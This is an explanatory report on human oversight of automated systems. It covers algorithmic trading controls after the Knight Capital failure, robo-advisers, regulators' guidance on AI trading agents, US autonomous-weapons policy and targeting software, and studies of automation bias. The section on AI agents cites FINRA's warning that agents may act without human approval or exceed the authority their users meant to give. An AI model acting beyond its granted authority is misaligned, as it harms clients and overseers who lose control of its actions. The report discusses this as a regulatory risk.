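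Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there as well. By the time the orders stopped, the firm had bought a net $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold a net $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of the incident. It also paid a $12 million penalty in what SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

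Human approval of the trades would not have prevented this, because the fault arose after customers had decided to place the 212 orders. Human monitoring did not prevent it either. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts, and lagged when volumes were high. They also had no clear instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system.

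Not every automatic limit would have helped, either. Power Peg kept sending small child orders, so a maximum order size could have let each one through. Knight had a price limit, but it did not cover orders received before the market opened, which included these 212. The most direct remedy would have been a control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which the SEC cites as an example of what was missing. It could have blocked further child orders as soon as their total exceeded the parent order.

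A firm-wide limit would have been a useful second defence. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The final positions came to at least $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes. At that pace, a working limit would have stopped the system in roughly a second, before anyone could have read the first alert.

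The European rules now address this type of failure with execution throttles, which limit repetition directly. ESMA also expects firms that split up orders to check the total of the child orders against the parent order, because checking each child order alone would not catch an algorithm stuck in a loop.

### A robo-adviser with one click

A robo-adviser is an online service that uses software to recommend or manage investments. Suppose one invests a client's €50,000, with 60 per cent in shares and 40 per cent in bonds. Shares then rise by 30 per cent while bonds stay level, so shares make up 66 per cent of a portfolio now worth €59,000. To restore the original mix, the software would sell €3,600 of shares and buy bonds with the proceeds.

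If the client agreed when she joined that the service could rebalance her portfolio whenever it saw fit, the service is providing portfolio management. Choosing the 60:40 mix herself probably would not change that, since the service still decides when to trade and which funds to sell. If the software shows her the proposed trades and waits for her approval, it is giving advice and then handling her order. If she never responds, it makes no trades, and her portfolio stays riskier than she intended. She could approve a list of eight specific trades with one click, because she would still be acting before each trade takes place, but a click that authorised future rebalancing would be a mandate.

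The test of discretion is whether the service needs the client's confirmation, not how carefully the client considers each proposal. A client who approves every proposal within three seconds is still receiving advice, whereas data protection guidance would treat an employee who did the same as a token reviewer. The weaker test does less harm in finance because the firm owes the client a suitability assessment whether it advises or manages. The difference between the two services can matter more over time, since a manager has continuing responsibility for a portfolio, while an adviser may have agreed only to a single recommendation.

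Her click does not have the same effect on whether the service is trading algorithmically. ESMA lists automated decisions to rebalance a portfolio among the activities that can count as algorithmic trading, and the software determined how much to sell. On ESMA's reading, the service could therefore be advising its client and trading algorithmically at the same time.

### A trader who accepts every suggestion

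Suppose a bank trader uses software that proposes 300 complete orders a day. She approves all of them, and each click sends an order to an exchange. Under ESMA's interpretation, the bank is trading algorithmically. How carefully she reviews the orders affects neither this classification nor the limits on the orders.

This protects the market from some of her lapses. If the software proposes 500,000 shares at €20 instead of 5,000 and she approves the €10 million order, a hard block at €1 million will still stop it. But if the software proposes the right number of shares in the wrong company, the order may pass every limit. Pre-trade controls can detect orders of abnormal size, price or frequency, but they cannot assess whether an order is a good investment.

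The bank might try to leave the regime by having the software only display ideas while she types each order herself. It could then argue that its algorithm merely informs her. That argument would be weaker if she always copied the software's price and quantity, because the algorithm would still be determining them in substance. ESMA's guidance does not settle this question. If the software does count as an algorithm that only informs her or only makes investment decisions, the lighter treatment applies whether or not she exercises any judgement.

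That makes some sense if the concern is market disruption. At one order every 20 seconds, she could type 1,440 in an eight-hour day, about as many as Knight's system executed in one second. This slower pace is the friction that Crootof and colleagues describe. It protects the bank's clients much less, since they could still receive 1,440 unsuitable investments a day. Their protection is the suitability duty, which applies to the bank's advice and portfolio management however it places the orders.

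### AI agents in advice and trading

Financial regulators have so far mostly applied these existing rules to AI. FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, treats its rules as technologically neutral in *GenAI*, part of its annual report published in December 2025. *GenAI* lists risks of AI agents, including that they may act without human approval or exceed the authority their user meant to give them. Exceeding authority is a familiar problem with human brokers who have discretion. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict their actions, but it does not specify which trades need approval.

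In January 2026 one of its executives, Ruppert, published *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which described six types of agent that member firms were starting to explore. One type analyses markets, devises trading strategies and executes transactions, with varying levels of human oversight. Ruppert warned that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less predictable than ordinary supervision is designed for. He added that his account created no new requirements.

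Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's obligations change materially once its AI can act as well as generate content. FINRA's own text supports a more modest conclusion, that firms may need supervision designed for the particular agent. FINRA's rules already cover recommendations that an AI system writes for a broker to send.

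The SEC withdrew its most ambitious proposal on the subject in June 2025. The 2023 proposal would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. It would have applied to both recommendations and discretionary trading. In the UK, the FCA said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones.

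ESMA gave more specific guidance on trading in its February 2026 briefing. It observed that some firms use AI, including generative AI, to produce signals that conventional trading algorithms turn into orders, often with no human intervention. Firms should account for the risks of these signals when they set pre-trade limits. They also have to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and should consider new tests after retraining a model, because many small adjustments could add up to a large untested change.

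The EU AI Act currently adds little to these requirements because its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not algorithmic trading. ESMA notes that the list is subject to annual review. Unless algorithmic trading is added, a bank's trading agent falls outside the Act's duty of human oversight, but financial rules still require real-time monitoring, hard limits and a way to cancel its orders.

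## Selecting and engaging targets: military autonomy policy

The EU AI Act excludes purely military systems, so it places no duties on a model that scores people as targets for an air strike. The United States has had a published policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The directive is an internal instruction of the Defense Department, which can revise it without a vote in Congress. The department now also uses the name Department of War, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), made few substantive changes. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it to reporters, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

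### Three classes of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target:

- An **autonomous** weapon system can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An **operator-supervised** weapon system is an autonomous one that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage.
- A **semi-autonomous** weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

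The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

A semi-autonomous weapon can still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones she selects, time the shot and steer itself to the target. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could keep going after losing the radio signal. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes this case and several others near the line.

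The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that the drone could be an autonomous weapon but works in practice as a semi-autonomous one. Under the directive, however, a weapon with both modes needs the same approval as an autonomous weapon, even if its operators always choose the targets themselves.

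Weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar transmitters and attacks them. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

### What the senior review covers

Weapons in all three classes need realistic testing, a legal review and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Autonomous weapons generally also need a *senior review*, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

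The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks;
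3. operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
4. autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The second and third exemptions also cover only weapons that select equipment as targets. They allow for attacks too fast for a person to approve every shot in response, such as a salvo of missiles fired at a ship.

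The department has to document why a weapon is exempt, but it publishes little about individual cases. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to report waivers to the congressional defence committees, with the reason and expected duration.

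### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's general standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. The directive does not define "appropriate", and the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon's environment.

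Some of that judgement can come well before an attack. A commander who knows that a stretch of sea contains only enemy warships might reasonably release a weapon that selects its target from among them, without anyone approving the particular ship. Unlike data protection law, the directive can allow such advance judgement if the reviewing officials find it appropriate.

Officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than the one in Directive 3000.09. In June 2026, one told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and maintains this principle in the directive. The 2023 text contains no such requirement, though the statement may still describe current practice. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, but it also found no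 official statement ruling this out.

### A tank formation that scatters

An operator using a semi-autonomous weapon can select a *specific target group* instead of picking out each target. The directive defines this as a discrete group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks".

Just Security tests this definition with the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the tanks drove off at 30 kilometres an hour, each could be up to 10 kilometres from where it started, and the drones would have to search more than 300 square kilometres.

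Whether the drones are still semi-autonomous depends on how they look for the tanks. If a surveillance aircraft has kept all 12 tanks in view and the drones attack only those, the drones are engaging targets the operator selected. If they attack any tank of the same model, they are selecting targets themselves. The directive expressly excludes a general class of target or "a particular model of tank" from its definition of a specific target group. Just Security suggests only that the directive's examples might rule out categories as broad as "any armored vehicle".

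In the hard case between these two, the drones look for tanks that probably belonged to the formation, based on their model, position and the direction of their tracks. The directive's closest guidance covers homing munitions that lock on to a target after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only the targets the operator selected.

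Tanks that had scattered across one square kilometre of empty desert might meet that standard. If they had spread over 300 square kilometres where other units were operating, the drone would have to infer which tanks were the right ones, and it is hard to see how the operator could be said to have selected the one it hit. According to Just Security, such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the drones then broke the laws of war.

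The directive sets no maximum time or distance for such a search. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area, the directive requires it to stop or ask the operator for more input. Drones whose radio link is jammed cannot ask, so they would have to stop. This is a military disadvantage, since jamming is one of the main reasons to give drones autonomy.

The commander could avoid this by authorising a two-hour search of the whole area before launch. But the drones would then be selecting targets within that area, so they would need senior review as autonomous weapons. The directive forbids commanders from using a weapon this way if it is approved only as semi-autonomous.

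### Software that nominates targets

The directive reserves the selection of targets for a person when the weapon is semi-autonomous, but that person may be choosing from a list that software has drawn up. In outline, the process works like this:

1. Software combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and other intelligence.
2. It detects objects or scores people, and marks some of them as possible targets.
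3. An analyst checks each nomination.
4. An officer with the necessary authority approves the strike.
5. A crew carries it out, often with an ordinary guided bomb or missile.

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so decision support software of this kind can fall outside it. The bomb needs no senior review either, because it hits only what a person selected. A military could therefore have software find, rank and locate every target, and give its analysts a few seconds for each, without having to submit any of it for senior review.

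The American military's main software of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. In Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, published by Bloomberg in 2024, a targeting officer said he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. But Manson also reported that Maven recognised tanks less reliably than soldiers did. It identified them correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers, and did much worse in snow. These figures are too old to show how accurate Maven is now.

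The Pentagon has since made Maven more central to its operations. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense designated it a program of record, which gives it an established place in the defence budget.

According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude, a commercial language model, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target.

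Early in the same war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS does not establish that AI nominated the school. The error still shows the limits of a quick check, because an analyst who sees the same outdated label as the software has no reason to object. To catch the mistake, she would have to look for newer evidence, which takes time.

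### Lavender: 20 seconds for each person

The most detailed public account of rapid approval comes from Israel's war in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine in April 2024, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The system was trained on data about known militants and used features such as frequent changes of phone or address.

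In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The number depended on where officers set the cut-off score. One source, who called his own role a rubber stamp, said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

Abraham reported that the army had manually checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that about 90 per cent were correct. It then allowed officers to rely on the list without examining the underlying intelligence. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no real connection to an armed group or only a loose one. Not all of them were targeted in a strike. Confirming that a target was a man would catch very few of these errors, since most of those wrongly marked were presumably men too.

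The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The sources were anonymous, and no outside body has been able to check either account against the army's records.

In both accounts a person approved each target, and the accounts differ over what that person did. The American directive would not bind Israel, but if it did, it would classify the weapons the same way under either account, because a person selected the target in both. The two accounts would lead to very different results under the European regulators' test of meaningful involvement in data protection law.

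### Should the software count as a weapon?

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing the gap by treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. It argues that the directive already defines autonomy by function, so the definition should cover the software that selects targets as well as the drone that strikes them.

The paper supports this with evidence from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions. A drone attack can require three to six people to carry out, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Ukraine's Delta software combines drone video with satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians. CSIS expects such software eventually to make decisions at every step from detecting a target to choosing the weapon.

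CSIS describes the new scope in two ways that would have different effects. Its formal definition of an autonomous weapon covers any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software like Maven would not meet this definition as long as a person approved every target. CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This broader version would include Maven, probably as a semi-autonomous system:

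| Arrangement | 2023 directive | CSIS's broader version |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot selects a tank and a missile homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| A ship's guns select incoming missiles while the crew watches | Operator-supervised | Operator-supervised |
| Software nominates buildings and an analyst approves each one | Software can fall outside | Probably semi-autonomous |
| Software selects targets and sends drones to strike them | Autonomous, if software and drones form one weapon system | Autonomous |

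The third row would change most. The software still would not need senior review, but it would need realistic testing, data sources that the relevant staff can audit, and an interface that helps operators make informed decisions. Testers of a system like the one Abraham describes could check how often it was wrong and whether its users could tell.

But the broader version may cover too much. A translation program, a map and the database that mislabelled the school could all lead to a kill. Applying the weapons rules to every such tool would be expensive, and the department might respond by making the tests a formality.

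Another objection is that the present definition may already cover the most dangerous software. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon plus the equipment and services it needs, so software that chooses targets and sends armed drones to attack them is arguably part of one. If so, the wider definition would make the most difference where a person still approves each target, but classifying the software as a weapon does not give that person more time to decide.

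Review by senior officials also suits a missile better than software that changes every few weeks. An autonomous weapon needs a new review whenever its algorithms differ substantially from the approved version. If Maven or its successors began to act without human approval, officials would have to either review the software often or delay updates for long periods, including some that might correct errors.

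Horowitz told NOTUS that the current directive was drafted to adapt to new technology. He suggested that Congress could do more good by writing into law the central role of humans in decisions about force. Just Security prefers an update that explains how the existing definitions apply to AI in planning and command. The most practical course may be to set separate testing, interface and record-keeping requirements for targeting software, without calling it a weapon. That would address the problem in the third row without affecting the translation program.

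### The overdue revision

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline of 3 September and requires the department to review the policy every year after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It could have changed its guidance privately, but the 2023 text remains the best public statement of the policy.

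The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This describes a human on the loop, and the memorandum does not require a person to approve an attack beforehand. The memorandum also orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems, which could cover targeting software even if the new directive does not.

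In a letter to the defense secretary a week later, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire. His question covered autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as well as targeting recommendations from decision support software. It makes sense to ask about both, since either can lead to a mistaken strike that kills a soldier.

The Pentagon has separately revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg reported in June that the document gives AI a larger role, according to *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a summary by the state-funded Russian outlet Life.ru. According to the headline, the Pentagon will entrust the choice of targets to AI, but the summary supports only the weaker claim that AI will matter more in the process.

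The department has continued to expand its autonomous forces while the revision is overdue. CSIS reports that the department's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the next steps towards a dedicated command.

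### The Senate's defence bill

Congress could put limits on autonomous weapons into a statute, which the department could not rewrite by itself. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill with detailed rules on military AI. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains that it would write the existing review process into law and require systems to:

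- allow operators to supervise them and stop an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give operators adequate data for monitoring
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

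The most important provision for targeting software is in the Senate bill, which, according to NOTUS, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's standard beyond weapons. But the bill does not specify what that judgement involves, so the department could argue that a 20-second check was appropriate. Records of why the software selected a target would at least help investigators challenge that argument.

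An amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would codify the directive, which would make the senior review harder to abolish. Small Wars Journal reported that the amendment would block the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Codifying the directive alone would not do this, because the reviewing officials could still approve a weapon that selects its own targets.

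The bill's progress has depended mostly on other disputes. In July, Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the war in Iran. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its own bill the following week, 216 to 212, and that its leaders planned to attach a contested voter identification measure. The provisions were still unsettled on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards.

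### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also set limits through its contracts. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology company.

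The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September, accepting the argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Another court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

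The June memorandum extends the government's position in this dispute. It requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

Anthropic's restriction separated models that support targeting from weapons that act alone, much as the directive does. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so a contract for "any lawful use" would probably allow Claude to be used in such a weapon if it had passed senior review. Anthropic's restriction would prevent that, but it would not by itself stop an analyst from approving Claude's suggestions as quickly as they arrived.

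### Thirteen years of UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The UN's New Agenda for Peace sought a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over how to define autonomous weapons.

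On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the rules, and that governments have not decided whether they will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

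The negotiators will have to choose between the two approaches in the American debate. A text about weapons that select and engage targets would cover the Harpy, and perhaps the drones searching for a scattered tank formation. To cover software that nominates people as targets for a human to approve, the negotiators would also need to specify what the approver must do.

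## Automation bias: what the experiments show

When software drafts a refusal for an official to sign, suggests a treatment to a doctor or proposes a target for an analyst to approve, that person is supposed to notice if the software is wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how well people do this. In some experiments people followed bad advice most of the time, while in others they gave good advice too little weight.

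### Two kinds of error

*Automation Bias*, an early study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot with this bias reads the computer's message and stops checking the instruments.

The bias leads to two kinds of error:

- A **commission error** is following a wrong output without checking it against other evidence, or despite evidence that contradicts it.
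- An **omission error** is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

Suppose software recommends refusing a benefit claim because of an income record that belongs to someone else. If the official signs the refusal even though the date of birth on the record does not match the file, she makes a commission error. If the software fails to flag that another claimant is entitled to a higher rate, and she pays the lower rate without checking, she makes an omission error. Requiring her to approve each refusal gives her a chance to avoid the first error but does little to prevent the second.

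### Complacency, justified trust and the cost of disagreeing

A person can approve a wrong recommendation for reasons other than automation bias.

*Complacency* means checking a system too rarely, often because it has worked well and the user is busy with other tasks. It can cause omission errors. A radiologist who studies a scan closely but then changes her correct reading to match the computer's shows automation bias without being complacent.

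Following a better judge can also be reasonable. Suppose software is right in 95 cases out of 100, a reviewer working alone would be right in 80, and she has no way to tell which recommendations are wrong. If she always follows the software, she will be right 95 times. A researcher who examined only the other five cases would find that she had followed bad advice every time. To show bias, an experiment must establish that the reviewer had other evidence that should have changed her mind.

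Some people know that a recommendation is wrong and approve it anyway. An official might have to write a two-page justification for every override, or have a manager who treats overrides as delays. Training her to recognise automation bias would not help, because her judgement is sound and she approves the recommendation to avoid the consequences of overriding it.

An organisation can also tell its staff to accept the output. The Israeli army reportedly did so with Lavender's list of suspected militants. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say the initial reports that officers had only seconds for each person were probably wrong. They attribute the army's use of Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the main problem was the army's policy, and individual officers' psychology mattered less.

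### Students and pilots in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the design. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

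Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always correct. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the correct information was on the screen. Only one of them followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

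The comparison group is the main strength of this design. Both groups faced the same unannounced events on the same display, so general boredom or a hard task cannot explain why one group missed so many more. The correct answer was also visible throughout, so participants had no good reason to trust the system's judgment over their own.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 faulty ones. At those rates, the aid would have stopped improving overall performance if about a fifth of the events had been faulty, assuming that the students behaved the same way.

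On average, the students estimated that the aid gave correct instructions 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a person can doubt a system and still leave the checking to it.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

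Skitka also compared students working alone with students in two-person crews and found no significant difference in either kind of error. The co-pilots also had to solve arithmetic problems, and they watched the same screen as the pilot. A second reviewer who assesses a case separately might do better.

### Radiologists with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether trained specialists are more resistant to automation bias. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The researchers planted 12 wrong suggestions among the next 40.

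The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, an article from RSNA, a radiologists' professional society. When the AI's suggestion was correct, they did hardly better than their junior colleagues. Their experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong, and even then they gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

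These figures do not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because no one read the images without a suggestion. Inexperienced readers scored 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but part of that gap may reflect help from the right suggestions. If these readers would have rated 65 per cent of the images correctly by themselves, for example, the wrong suggestions lowered their score by about 45 points and the right ones raised it by 15.

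*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI advice. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to reach the right answer, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below the baseline.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

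Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. This measures how much the advice influenced them, but not how biased they were, because it includes changes that corrected a mistake. They also had good reason to want help, because in the practice rounds they identified only 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly, and guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50 per cent.

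Kahn and her colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. The cadets changed their answers 14 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for the public sample. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told testing was still under way. What people were told about testing made almost no difference in the public sample.

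Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped the cadets judge when to trust the advice, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, so they had less reason to rely on advice. During practice, they had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public sample.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. The advice was wrong in about half of the trials that included it, so if the 9 per cent is a share of all those trials, they followed roughly 18 per cent of the wrong recommendations. Both figures are far below the 65 per cent in the flight simulator. One likely reason is that participants had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, whereas the students in the simulator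 received the instruction straight away.

### Doctors and wrong advice from ChatGPT

A language model can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong recommendation, which might make it more persuasive than a bare score. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

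Half the doctors had access to the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent in the other group. They also chose the right diagnosis less often, in 76 per cent of cases compared with 90 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18 for choosing the right diagnosis.

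These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in each of those. Only about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

The trial compared wrong advice with right advice. It had no group without AI, so some of the difference reflects how much the right advice helped the other doctors. It also did not compare fluent explanations with plain ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

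No comparable trial seems to have given officials wrong advice from a language model. The gap is significant because much of the law on automated decisions concerns benefits, immigration and policing.

### People who give the machine too little weight

The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75 per cent of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

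Rejecting correct output from an automated system can be just as dangerous as automation bias. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, by contrast, two accidents involving Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to faulty automated identification and partly to an organisation that relied on the automatic settings by default.

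The most detailed evidence that experts underuse AI comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with an AI system's estimate of how likely each disease was, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. The radiologists' average accuracy improved when they saw the clinical history, which the AI did not have, but not when they saw the AI's estimates.

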